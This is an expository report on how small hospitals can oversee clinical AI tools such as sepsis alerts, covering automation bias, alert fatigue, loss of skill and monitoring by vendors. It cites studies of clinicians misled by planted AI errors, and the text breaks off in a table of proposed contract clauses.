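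The balance could be different at a small hospital. The second version is more accurate before clinicians suspect sepsis, and a hospital with one doctor on duty at night may overlook more patients than a large teaching hospital, so the alert could help more than four patients. But in MetroHealth's trial an emergency pharmacist responded to alerts, and a small hospital may not have one, so the alert could also help less.

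Staff could instead spend the 114 hours on a simpler safeguard, about nine two-minute bedside screenings a day. Screening by nurses also produces false alarms and misses cases, but everyone can see how the screening score works, and it doesn't change when a vendor updates its software. It is unclear whether this helps patients more than a model that staff check by hand, and the answer may depend on how many nurses are on duty.

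Hospitals face considerable pressure to adopt AI anyway. *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution* (Zionts and Tahir, 2026) reports that a $50 billion federal program for rural health is about to bring many new AI tools to rural areas, despite little evidence that they improve access to care or patients' health there. Batchelder and Dale warn that small hospitals that hesitate to develop a structured approach to AI could fall further behind. That concern is reasonable for tools that work on the hospital's patients, but a hospital loses nothing by going without a tool that doesn't work on them.

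How much a hospital loses by going without a tool also depends on the tool. A score that predicts readmission may add little in a town where the nurses know most of the patients. Software that flags a possible stroke on a scan could matter a great deal where no radiologist is on site at night, and the hospital might reasonably use it with less checking than it would like. Before launching a sepsis alert, a hospital could require that a named nurse get two protected hours a week to review it. If the nurse loses those hours for a whole quarter, the hospital would turn the alert off and use bedside screening instead.

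## Clinicians as the last check

A hospital that has neither tested its model nor set aside time to check it still has doctors and nurses who see the output. BMJ Future Health (2026) notes that the Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review an AI tool's output before anyone acts on it. It calls the assumption behind this advice fragile, because clinicians who are already short of time and attention must supervise the software as well as care for patients.

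Clinicians can fail as the last check through automation bias or alert fatigue. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, when people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, when they overlook a problem that the software did not flag. Alert fatigue instead makes clinicians respond less to all warnings, including correct ones, after they have seen many false or unhelpful ones.

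| | Software | Clinician | Example with a sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of commission | Wrong advice | Follows it | Gives large amounts of fluid to a patient who has heart failure, not sepsis |
| Error of omission | No warning | Does not look for the problem | Sends a feverish patient home because no alert appeared |
| Alert fatigue | Correct warning | Dismisses it | Closes the tenth alert of the shift without examining the patient |

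Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. If a hospital raises its threshold for sepsis alerts, alert fatigue should ease, but more patients with sepsis will trigger no alert, which creates more opportunities for errors of omission.

### Following wrong advice

In the 2023 paper *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

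| Radiologists | Correct when the AI rating was correct | Correct when the AI rating was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. The table probably overstates the harm, because nobody rated the images without advice, and the gap between the columns therefore combines the help from correct ratings with the damage from wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also notes that the AI system was simulated, so the figures do not carry over directly to a real product. The order of events is realistic, though, because clinicians would also come to trust a model that works at first before it deteriorates and misleads them.

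*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, according to The Hospitalist. They read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. A standard model with explanations raised their accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, and a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points.

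Doctors' deference to AI advice is partly a deference to advice in general. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labeled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made doctors less accurate regardless of its label. A hospital should therefore expect its clinicians to show some deference to any confident recommendation.

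Later research has turned to language models, which can present a wrong answer in fluent, persuasive prose. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomized trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

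Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. If that whole difference came from the three altered cases, accuracy on those cases was about 29 points lower. This trial also had no group without AI, so it shows how much the errors lowered performance compared with error-free advice, but not whether the physicians would have done better alone.

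In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answer 16 multiple-choice questions. After each unaided answer, the physicians saw an AI assistant's response and the sources it cited, judged whether the sources supported the response, and could change their answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

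Physicians switched to the AI's answer 64% of the time when only the AI was right, and kept their own answer 65% of the time when only they were right. They were using some judgment, but it often failed when a wrong answer seemed to have good sources. When the AI was wrong and the physician had initially been right, physicians gave up the correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a citation supported the AI, compared with 2 of the 25 cases without such a citation.

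These rates suggest what would happen if a model like this deteriorated:

Net gain in correct answers ≈ 0.64 × (cases only the AI gets right) − 0.35 × (cases only the physician gets right)

The study included 171 cases of the first kind and 48 of the second. The gain would shrink as the AI got worse, but it would become a loss only when the second kind outnumbered the first by about 1.8 to 1. This assumes that physicians kept relying on the AI to the same extent, which nobody has tested. If they did, the tool could lose most of its value while each physician still saw a mixture of good and bad answers.

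In a task with a cutoff, experts who switch to the AI's side can also introduce more errors than they correct. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested medical experts as they estimated the percentage of cancerous cells in tissue images. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts changed their estimates to the AI's side of a 25% cutoff 67 times. These changes corrected 29 errors and introduced 38 (about 7% of all assessments). Time pressure did not make the introduced errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger.

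### Missing what the software did not flag

Errors of omission matter more for a sepsis alert, since even a working model gives no warning for many patients who have sepsis. The most direct recent evidence again comes from mammography. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a pilot study published in July 2026 by a team led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham. Ten readers examined 60 cases without AI, then again at least six weeks later with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas.

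The tool failed to mark the cancer in 14 of the cases. The median reader detected 71% of these cancers (about ten) without the tool, but only 39% (five or six) with it. Eye tracking showed that readers using the tool also fixed their gaze on these cases slightly less often and for slightly less time.

False marks did less damage. Of the cancer-free cases that the tool marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with the tool and 21% without it. The researchers concluded that vendors should put more effort into avoiding missed cancers, because readers can dismiss a false mark. The study was small, and the researchers had selected the cases so that the tool missed 14 of 40 cancers. But the result agrees with older work on computer-aided detection, cited in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, in which readers given incorrect prompts missed cancers they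 had found unaided.

How far this applies to sepsis is uncertain. A radiologist has to read every image, whether or not the software marks it, but a nurse with several patients may not reassess one of them for sepsis unless something prompts it. A missed alert could therefore do more harm on a ward. But nurses measure vital signs anyway, and a patient who looks very ill attracts attention even without an alert.

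### When clinicians stop responding

Researchers have studied alert fatigue for longer than they have studied clinical AI. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians who received automatic reminders in their record system. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received in a visit. Acceptance also fell as more of the reminders repeated earlier ones about the same patient.

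Repeat alerts are a particular problem with a sepsis model that calculates a new score every 15 minutes. Hospitals can mute them, but Tuttle and colleagues' results suggest that muting may hide a correct alert that follows a false one.

The small hospital in the earlier example receives about three sepsis alerts a week, which seems tolerable. But its clinicians also receive warnings about drug interactions, allergies and overdue tests, and how they respond to any one alert probably depends on how many they receive in total. Checking the sepsis model alone would not show whether staff are overloaded.

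Fatigue also makes a failing model harder to notice. If staff already dismiss nearly every alert, the override rate will hardly change when the model gets worse. Researchers know little about how often this happens in practice. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, lists alert fatigue, over-reliance and loss of skill among the harms that future studies need to work out how to measure alongside accuracy.

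### Loss of skill

A clinician can catch a model's mistakes only if they can do the task without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) tested whether routine AI use weakens that ability. Four centers in Poland introduced software that highlights possible polyps during a colonoscopy, then used it for some examinations and not for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

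Doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so it does not prove that the software caused the decline. The two groups included different patients, and workload or other conditions at the centers may have changed between the two periods. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took years to learn. The doctors may instead have concentrated less when they knew the software was off, which would be easier to reverse.

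Both explanations matter to a hospital that plans to switch off a failing model. In the first weeks without the sepsis alert, its staff might recognize sepsis less well than they did before they had it. This is another reason to have a replacement ready, such as a bedside score, and to practice using it while the model is still running.

### Studies in which clinicians did better with AI

Clinicians can make fewer errors with AI, despite the evidence of automation bias. The largest study in everyday care, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), covers 39,849 visits to 15 primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Penda Health, which runs the clinics, wrote it with OpenAI. Some clinicians had AI Consult, a language-model assistant that checked their records during the visit and warned of possible errors. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of visits and found that clinicians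 with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

The result depended on a lot of support. Penda had used automatic reminders for common conditions for years and had already tried an earlier version of the assistant. Its quality team used that experience to redesign the tool to step in at important decisions without causing alert fatigue. Penda also worked with clinicians to get them to use it. A 25-bed hospital that switches on a vendor's tool has no comparable team, so it can't assume it would get the same benefit.

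The AI at Penda was checking the clinicians, so the study's finding that software can catch human errors doesn't show that clinicians can catch the software's errors.

A randomized trial in lung pathology comes closer to answering the second question. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 observations in which pathologists had AI assistance. The AI's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of them (2.3%). Pathologists became less accurate with AI in 32 observations (0.6%), and in 12 of those they had clearly adopted an AI error. These results are far more reassuring than those of the 2023 mammography experiment, where 30% of the later ratings were wrong. But most of the difference may come from how rarely the lung model erred, and hospitals most need clinicians to catch errors when a model has started making them often.

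Real consultations may also differ from written cases. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* examined whether specialists copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could not reliably distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's output from notes by doctors who didn't, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. This suggests the doctors did not simply adopt the output, but the researchers did not plant errors to see whether the doctors would catch them.

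*AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes three randomized trials of language models. In the first, from 2024, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. In the second, physicians with GPT-4 managed patients better but took longer. In the third, from 2026, clinicians diagnosed more accurately with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted the AI before or after forming their own opinion. Yet physicians with AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone in any of these trials. If physicians consistently caught the software's mistakes and accepted its correct answers, the combination should have done better.

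### Training, explanations and deciding first

**Training.** The physicians in the Pakistani trial had all completed a 20-hour course on the limits of language models and how to evaluate their output. Planted errors still misled many of them. The course may have reduced the problem, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. A small hospital would struggle to give temporary staff even part of that training.

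**Explanations** have a weak record. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, the biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanations were images that highlighted what the model had used. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, clinicians were misled even when the images clearly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

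Explanations also add little when the AI is right. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, but highlighting the relevant parts of the image raised it only to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, intensive care physicians in a simulated sepsis case examined a mannequin, prescribed fluids and drugs to support blood pressure, and then saw safe or unsafe AI advice. They looked longer at the unsafe advice, but not at the explanations that could have helped them see why it was unsafe. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is much easier than doing the task alone. An explanation that links to the wrong laboratory value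 might make checking that easy, but a general list of risk factors probably wouldn't.

Showing clinicians how confident a model is in each output is mostly an untested idea. In a press release from RSNA, the radiology society whose journal published the mammography experiment, Dratsch suggests displaying the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The experiment didn't test any of these. Epic's sepsis score is not a probability, so displaying it could give clinicians a false sense of precision. A confidence figure also can't keep clinicians from overlooking the patients the software misses if the software displays nothing for those patients.

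**Deciding before seeing the advice** has better support. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance on AI, but it doesn't always prevent it. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all committed to an answer first, and when the AI was wrong they still gave up about a third of their correct answers.

For a sepsis alert, deciding first would mean that a nurse assesses each patient on a fixed schedule and records a judgment before looking at the score. The expected benefit is inferred from other tasks. Nurses would assess patients even when no alert appears, which could reduce errors of omission. Their records would also show which patients they suspected of having sepsis but the model did not flag, and the person who searches for missed cases could use this information. The assessments take nursing time, and the benefit disappears if nurses start checking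 the score first.

### One wrong output and a failing model

A clinician who rejects a bad recommendation protects one patient but does not necessarily learn anything about the model, because even a model that works exactly as it did in testing makes mistakes. To detect drift, someone has to notice that mistakes have become more frequent, which requires counting cases and knowing the earlier error rate.

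Suppose four doctors share the work equally at the small hospital with 60 sepsis cases a year, so each sees 15. At 60% sensitivity, the model gives no alert for about six of those 15 patients. At 45%, it gives none for about eight. But even at 60%, the number without an alert could range from two to ten in a year by chance, so a doctor with a perfect memory still couldn't tell that the model had deteriorated. A temporary doctor covering two weeks would see two or three cases and have no earlier rate to compare them with.

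False alerts reveal even less, because a doctor who follows up ten alerts would expect about eight false ones either way.

Doctors also don't learn the outcome of every case, because some patients are diagnosed only after a transfer and others go home and return during someone else's shift. If a doctor hears about only half of the missed cases, the increase from six to eight looks like an increase from three to four.

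Missed cases also don't prompt anyone to think about the software. A doctor who recognizes sepsis without an alert naturally goes on to treat the patient. The hospital learns about the miss only if the doctor remembers that an alert should have appeared and takes the time to log the missing alert as a complaint.

Clinicians are much better at noticing obvious nonsense and sudden changes, such as the surge in sepsis alerts that Michigan's nurses reported in spring 2020. A doctor can also spot a score that belongs to the wrong patient or a scribe's note that describes an examination that never happened. A hospital can reasonably count on its staff to catch and report failures like these, provided they know whom to call.

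### One doctor at night

These experiments were not designed to study hospitals with a single doctor on duty or with temporary staff, so we can only infer how the results apply there, but they mostly suggest greater risk. Inexperienced radiologists were the most easily misled. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with incorrect AI output more often, and that people defer more when advice is harder to verify. At night, a doctor in a small hospital may be a generalist who has no colleague to ask and waits a long time for laboratory results, which makes a sepsis alert hard to verify.

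Temporary doctors could be better or worse than permanent ones at catching a model's errors. They have had less time to come to rely on the local alert, so they may be less reassured when it doesn't fire. But they don't know whether it usually fires late or whether nurses stopped trusting it after the last upgrade. A short handover sheet with the model's threshold, known weaknesses and a contact for problems would take little effort to write, although no study reviewed here has tested whether one helps.

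*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, argues that a human in the loop is not enough when clinicians can't detect errors, lack time to question the output or face too many recommendations. A doctor covering both an emergency department and a ward overnight can face all three problems.

### The review of 12 deployments

Hospitals could compensate for how little each clinician can observe by collecting clinicians' reports and having someone look for patterns, but they may rarely do so. In *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, Yesil (2026) reports on a review of clinical AI deployments in 12 studies. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies described a formal way for clinicians to oversee the tool after launch.

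Yesil does not name the review or link to it, so readers can't check how its authors chose the 12 studies or what they counted as formal oversight. Yesil also overstates the finding by saying that oversight vanishes once the software goes live. A paper about building and launching a model may leave out what happened later, and a hospital may have had a committee that the paper didn't mention. Twelve studies also provide little evidence about the many hospitals that never publish anything.

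Evans (2026) notes that the many frameworks and reporting guidelines for developing and evaluating clinical decision support software have limitations in how they cover the involvement of health professionals. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps*, which developed a checklist for England's National Health Service, found that staff often had no clear way to report a disagreement with an AI tool. It also applied the checklist to two past deployments and found that plans for monitoring and stopping the tool were less complete at launch than the paperwork on data protection and purchasing.

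A small hospital could give its clinicians such a route with one phone number and one named person. It would still need to ask the receiving hospital about the patients it transfers, and a monthly call could reveal sepsis cases that neither the model nor the first doctor recognized. If the hospital sees five sepsis cases a month and transfers perhaps one or two of them, the call would be short.

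## Monitoring by the vendor

A doctor in a small hospital sees too few cases to tell that a model has deteriorated, but its vendor may have hundreds of customers and employs people who know how the software works. To notice a failure, the vendor needs information about what happens at each hospital. A hospital without informatics staff benefits only if the vendor also tells someone there what it found.

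### What a vendor can see

How much a vendor can monitor depends largely on where the model runs. With a hosted model, which runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor can record both the patient data sent in and the score returned. If the model is installed locally, on the hospital's own computers, the vendor may see nothing unless the hospital sends logs or allows remote access. Contracts and privacy law can also limit what the vendor may keep and study.

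| Information | Hosted model | Locally installed model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, missing data and scores | Usually visible to the vendor | Visible only if the hospital shares logs |
| Alerts shown and overrides | Visible if the vendor also supplies the screen where alerts appear | Visible only if the hospital shares logs |
| Confirmed diagnoses | In the hospital's records, and someone has to define and count them | The same |
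| Outcomes after transfer | In another hospital's records | The same |

An EHR vendor has an advantage here because its product also stores the laboratory results, orders and diagnoses that follow an alert. But someone has to choose and apply a definition of sepsis before these data can show which patients had it. If a small hospital transfers a patient who turns out to have sepsis, the vendor could connect the patient's records at the two hospitals only if both used its system and gave permission.

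A vendor can detect some failures without knowing any outcomes. In the earlier example, a doubling of missing blood counts would probably show up within a month, but the hospital needed someone to extract the log. The vendor of a hosted model may already have that log.

The vendor can also detect problems by pooling alert counts from many hospitals. Suppose 100 hospitals like the one in the example use the same model and together receive about 1,283 alerts a month. If an update wrongly suppresses one alert in ten, each hospital loses about one alert a month, which nobody would notice. But the total falls by about 128, more than chance would normally explain (3 × √1,283, or about 107). In practice the vendor would need a higher threshold than 107, because alerts also rise and fall with the flu season. The count also wouldn't show whether the lost alerts were correct.

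The vendor's findings have to reach someone who can act on them, but its engineers may fix a fault without telling any customer. If they do write to the hospital, the message may go to whoever handled the last upgrade, and the nurses who rely on the model's alerts may never hear about it.

### Device makers and scribe companies

A device maker that doesn't also supply the EHR usually sees less than an EHR vendor. A company that sells software for reading scans receives the image and returns a result, but the radiologist's report and the patient's later course stay in other systems. The company could still notice a sudden change in its software's output. When an upgrade to British mammography machines tripled the number of women an AI tool recalled, the tool's maker could have seen the jump if it received monthly counts, even without knowing who had cancer.

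Device makers don't want regulators to require such monitoring for every product. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA received more than 100 comments when it asked how to monitor AI devices in use. AdvaMed, an industry group, said existing quality rules were enough. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association suggested that locked models, which don't change on their own, may not need monitoring after sale. That overlooks changes around the model. Kopanitsa followed four systems, and calibration worsened in all of them even though nobody had altered them.

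An AI scribe vendor may have the recording, the draft note and the clinician's corrections. Corrections are useful feedback but hard to interpret. If clinicians start making half as many, the notes may have improved, or the clinicians may have stopped reading them carefully. Clinicians also can't correct an omission they don't notice.

Oracle's *Avoid the Pitfalls of Healthcare AI* (2026) warns that a language model can write a well-organized summary that leaves out a critical laboratory result. Oracle directs this warning at standalone models, and it has an interest in doing so because it sells AI built into its own record system. But any supplier must compare the summary with the patient's record to find such omissions.

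### Epic's validation and monitoring tools

Epic has long given customers ways to test its models. *For Clinicians, by Clinicians*, published by Epic, describes a "validation utility" that let each health system see how well the sepsis model identified septic patients in its own population.

In 2024, Epic released seismometer, a free, open-source program that works with other companies' models as well as Epic's own. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic releases open-source AI validation tool for health systems*, Epic aimed it mainly at data scientists and clinicians, and the first release did not cover generative AI.

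According to Epic's *Getting Started*, the hospital has to prepare two tables. One lists each prediction score with the patient and the time, and the other lists events such as treatments and confirmed outcomes. A configuration file defines each column for the program. Someone then runs a notebook, a document that combines code with charts, and has to run it again with new data for each later check.

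The sample events table in Epic's instructions lists the same patient under two definitions of sepsis, with times nine minutes apart. The hospital has to decide which definition to use for the true outcome.

According to Epic's *User Guide*, the program charts sensitivity, PPV, calibration and warning time once the data are in place, and it can break the results down by hospital or patient group. It also flags possible problems with the inputs, such as data that staff don't always record. These flags could reveal the missing-data failures that Kopanitsa found, but only when someone runs the notebook.

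The results also take skill to interpret. The calibration chart plots observed rates against predicted risks, and Epic tells users in its guide that points above the diagonal mean the model predicts too many cases. On a standard chart, with observed rates on the vertical axis, they mean it predicts too few. A statistician would probably catch this, but a manager who followed the guide could adjust the alert threshold in the wrong direction.

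The program's fairness audit compares the model's results for each group of patients with those for the largest group. With a tolerance of 25%, it flags any result below 0.8 times or above 1.25 times the largest group's. If the model catches 60% of sepsis cases in every group, the measured sensitivity for a group with 15 cases a year would fall outside these limits by chance in about 30% of years. Epic says experts who know the model and its context should carry out this audit.

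Epic has also described a wider "AI trust and assurance" suite that collects and maps data automatically and updates its dashboards. Seth Hain, an Epic executive, called data mapping the most time-consuming part of validation, so automating it could greatly help small hospitals. But the hospital still has to supply data on outcomes. Hain explained in UC San Diego's *Epic plans to launch AI validation software for healthcare organizations* that health systems combine their own outcome data with information about the models. Duke Health and the University of Wisconsin's health system planned to study the suite and share the results with Epic, partly to make it easier to use in community and rural hospitals.

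Epic's *Predictive DSI* (2025), published in March, summarizes how the company assesses, reduces and monitors risk in the predictive models it supplies. "DSI" stands for decision support intervention, the federal term for such tools. A summary of company-wide practices can help a hospital choose a product, but it cannot replace a result from that hospital.

Local fine-tuning also requires the customer's staff. Dutta and colleagues report that Epic defined the structure, inputs and training settings of the sepsis model used at Mass General Brigham. The health system's team matched those inputs to its local data and trained the model on data from January to May 2023. Fine-tuning fits a model to past patients but doesn't test whether it still fits current ones. To test that, the team calculated accuracy for each week of its silent test and found no drift in five and a half months.

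### Oracle Health and other vendors

Oracle Health, formerly Cerner, describes a different arrangement, in which it monitors the models itself. Before releasing a model, Oracle's developers must plan how they will monitor its inputs and performance (Oracle, 2024). *Developing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Oracle, 2026) explains that results beyond set thresholds trigger review, retraining or other corrective action. The company also gives clinicians a model card, a standard description of a model's purpose, data and performance, in the record system.

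Oracle's monitoring could suit a hospital without informatics staff, because Oracle does the technical work. But neither document states that Oracle will tell a hospital when its model crosses a threshold, or explains how Oracle learns which patients had the condition. Oracle's example of monitoring is for a billing model, whose codes Oracle may be able to check without knowing what happened to the patient.

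Customers may also need to do some of the work themselves. USA Health, an Alabama health system, began using Oracle's St. John Sepsis alert in August 2021 and added treatment workflows that October. USA Health describes monitoring and understanding its own data as part of the project.

| Service | Who runs it | Needs local outcomes? | Warns the hospital unprompted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's open-source program | The hospital's analyst | Yes | No, someone has to run it |
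| Epic's wider suite | The hospital, with automated data collection | Yes | Dashboards update, but someone has to look at them |
| Local fine-tuning of Epic's sepsis model | The health system's analysts, using Epic's design | Yes | No, it adjusts the model but does not monitor it |
| Oracle's internal monitoring | Oracle | Oracle doesn't specify | Oracle makes no public promise to do so |

Meditech and TruBridge also supply record systems to many small hospitals, and their services may differ from Epic's and Oracle's. Their customers should ask their vendor for written answers to the same questions and an example of a real warning it has sent to a hospital. Oracle's two documents and the guides to Epic's program include no such example.

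### A vendor's pediatric sepsis model

A hospital that can't test a model often has only the vendor's accuracy figures. Kandaswamy, Orenstein and colleagues (2025) checked such figures in *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model*, a study of two emergency departments in a large children's health system between January 2021 and April 2024. When the model's score for a child crossed the threshold, an alert interrupted the nurse, and clinicians then met briefly to decide whether the child might have sepsis.

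The researchers evaluated the model using the alert threshold and timing from actual use. It performed substantially worse than the vendor had reported. They explain that published figures are hard to apply to other hospitals because workflows, record-keeping and patients differ.

Care nevertheless became somewhat faster after the alert went live. The average time to the first antibiotic fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a change at the edge of statistical significance. Children also received their first dose of intravenous fluid about 17 minutes sooner. The share of children with sepsis who died within 30 days fell from 6.1% (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), but this could be chance. The share of visits with recorded sepsis also rose, from 0.28% to 0.34%, so staff may simply have been finding milder cases.

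The alert may therefore have been useful despite falling short of the vendor's figures. But a hospital relying on those figures would have misjudged how many children the model would miss or how many false alerts it would send.

*Development and Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model* compared a hospital's own model with a vendor's pediatric sepsis model in a narrower group, children who were going to intensive care and had received fluids but no antibiotics. The hospital's model had an AUROC of 0.82 and the vendor's 0.58. The comparison favored the hospital's model because its developers had built it for these children. Still, the result suggests that a model meant for all children may predict sepsis poorly in the sickest ones.

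Studies can also support a vendor's figures. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for the second version of its adult sepsis model, and Wong and colleagues measured 0.82 to 0.92. But that figure counts each stay once, which a hospital would need to know because Tuttle and colleagues found much lower accuracy when they judged every score separately. Wong and colleagues received Epic's figure in an online meeting with its employees. According to Dutta and colleagues, Epic makes the full details of the model's development available to its customers, but a hospital still choosing a vendor would not have access to them.

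Small hospitals need the vendor's help most with rare conditions. Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 children a year in its emergency department and 0.34% of them have sepsis. It would take about 20 years to collect the 67 cases needed to detect a fall in sensitivity from 60% to 45%. A vendor with 200 such customers could collect them in about five weeks, if every hospital reported its confirmed cases.

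### Why vendors should be responsible, and why that is not enough

Epic had 42% of the US acute care market in 2024, according to TechTarget, so one competent monitoring team there could protect patients in a great many hospitals. The vendor can also see the model's code and training data, which a hospital usually can't. If it finds a programming error, it can write one correction for every customer. Asking hundreds of small hospitals to find the same error separately would waste effort, and most would fail.

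A vendor can't always fix every site at once, as customers' slow move to Epic's second sepsis model showed. When a model is fine-tuned locally, each health system has its own version, and the vendor has to check each one separately because a test at one site no longer shows how the model works at another.

Vendors also have a conflict of interest. A vendor that announces a failure may lose sales, have to pay for repairs and give patients' lawyers evidence. When critics raised this concern about Epic's testing software, Corey Miller, an Epic vice president, replied that the software was independent of Epic's code and worked with any company's models. The software is also open source, so anyone can check it for biased calculations. That doesn't help if the test's inputs favor the vendor or if nobody outside the company learns the result.

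The choice of outcome definition can change a model's measured performance, especially at small sites. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the two critical access hospitals had 102 sepsis cases under the Sepsis-3 definition, 31 under the federal surveillance definition and 19 under the SEP-1 quality measure. The model's AUROC was 0.89 under the first two and 0.97 under SEP-1. A vendor could honestly report the higher figure, although it rests on 19 sepsis cases. Excluding some scores, such as the early ones that Epic advises hospitals to disregard, can also change the result.

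The contract determines whether any of the vendor's assurances are binding. In the disclaimer to its 2026 document, for example, Oracle tells readers not to rely on the document when making purchasing decisions and says that it can't become part of any contract with the company. Such disclaimers are common, but a hospital that chose Oracle because of its monitoring would need separate contract terms requiring Oracle to provide it.

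Hospitals should look for the same gap in other agreements. An agreement may let the vendor update a model without notice, refuse access to its logs or limit what it owes after an error. It may also make the customer responsible for checking every output, which a 25-bed hospital has no means of doing.

### The American Hospital Association's letter

Hospitals have asked regulators to put more of this work on vendors. The American Hospital Association, which has nearly 5,000 members, writes in its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) that vendors "must be responsible for the ongoing integrity of the tools they sell." It wants standards that set performance measures, thresholds for further evaluation and rules for informing users. Depending on a device's risk, the maker's duties could range from periodic retesting to continuous surveillance.

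The association argues that hospitals struggle to find flaws in models whose workings they can't see. It adds that rural and critical access hospitals may lack the staff or money for continual measurement. The American College of Surgeons also told the FDA that monitoring should be the vendor's job.

Yet in the same letter, the association asks the FDA to make clear that measurement standards would not apply to clinical decision support or administrative tools. It points out that the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law, excludes some decision support from the definition of a medical device if clinicians independently review its recommendations. It adds that hospitals often build such tools for a particular problem, perhaps for only six months, and that new requirements could delay them. The association also wants the FDA to spend its limited resources on riskier products.

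The legal argument is the strongest, because the FDA can't regulate software that Congress has placed outside its authority. Depending on how far that exclusion reaches, the exemption could remove sepsis alerts, scores for patients who are getting worse and readmission models from the proposed standards. Scheduling and billing tools would also be exempt, but software that detects disease on scans would generally still be covered.

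Two sepsis models could therefore face different rules, even though their alerts might look much the same to a nurse. Epic sold the first version of its model without FDA review, while Dutta and colleagues cite another company's sepsis tool that the FDA has authorized.

The other reasons don't apply well to vendors' products. Organizations were still using Epic's first sepsis model seven years after its release, so it was not a six-month project. Independent review by clinicians is also a weak safeguard, especially when the model misses a patient, because it then makes no recommendation for them to review.

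The association notes that many rural, critical access and safety-net hospitals have not deployed AI, but half of the critical access hospitals in its 2024 survey used predictive AI, nearly always including a model from their EHR vendor. If the FDA adopted both of the association's requests, vendors would have to monitor scanning software but might not have to monitor the models these hospitals use most. A narrower exemption for tools that a hospital builds for its own temporary use would address the concern about delay without exempting products sold to hundreds of hospitals.

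### Contract clauses for a hospital without analysts

A hospital can ask its vendor for warnings without waiting for regulators. A good starting point is the American Medical Informatics Association's *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real World* (2025). It calls for version control, audit trails, documentation of updates, and openness about changes in performance and the steps taken in response. These are recommendations to the FDA, but a hospital could turn them into contract terms.

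| Clause | What the hospital would receive | Failure it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly report | Numbers of patients scored, alerts and missing inputs, each with its usual range | A stopped model, a flood of alerts or late laboratory data |
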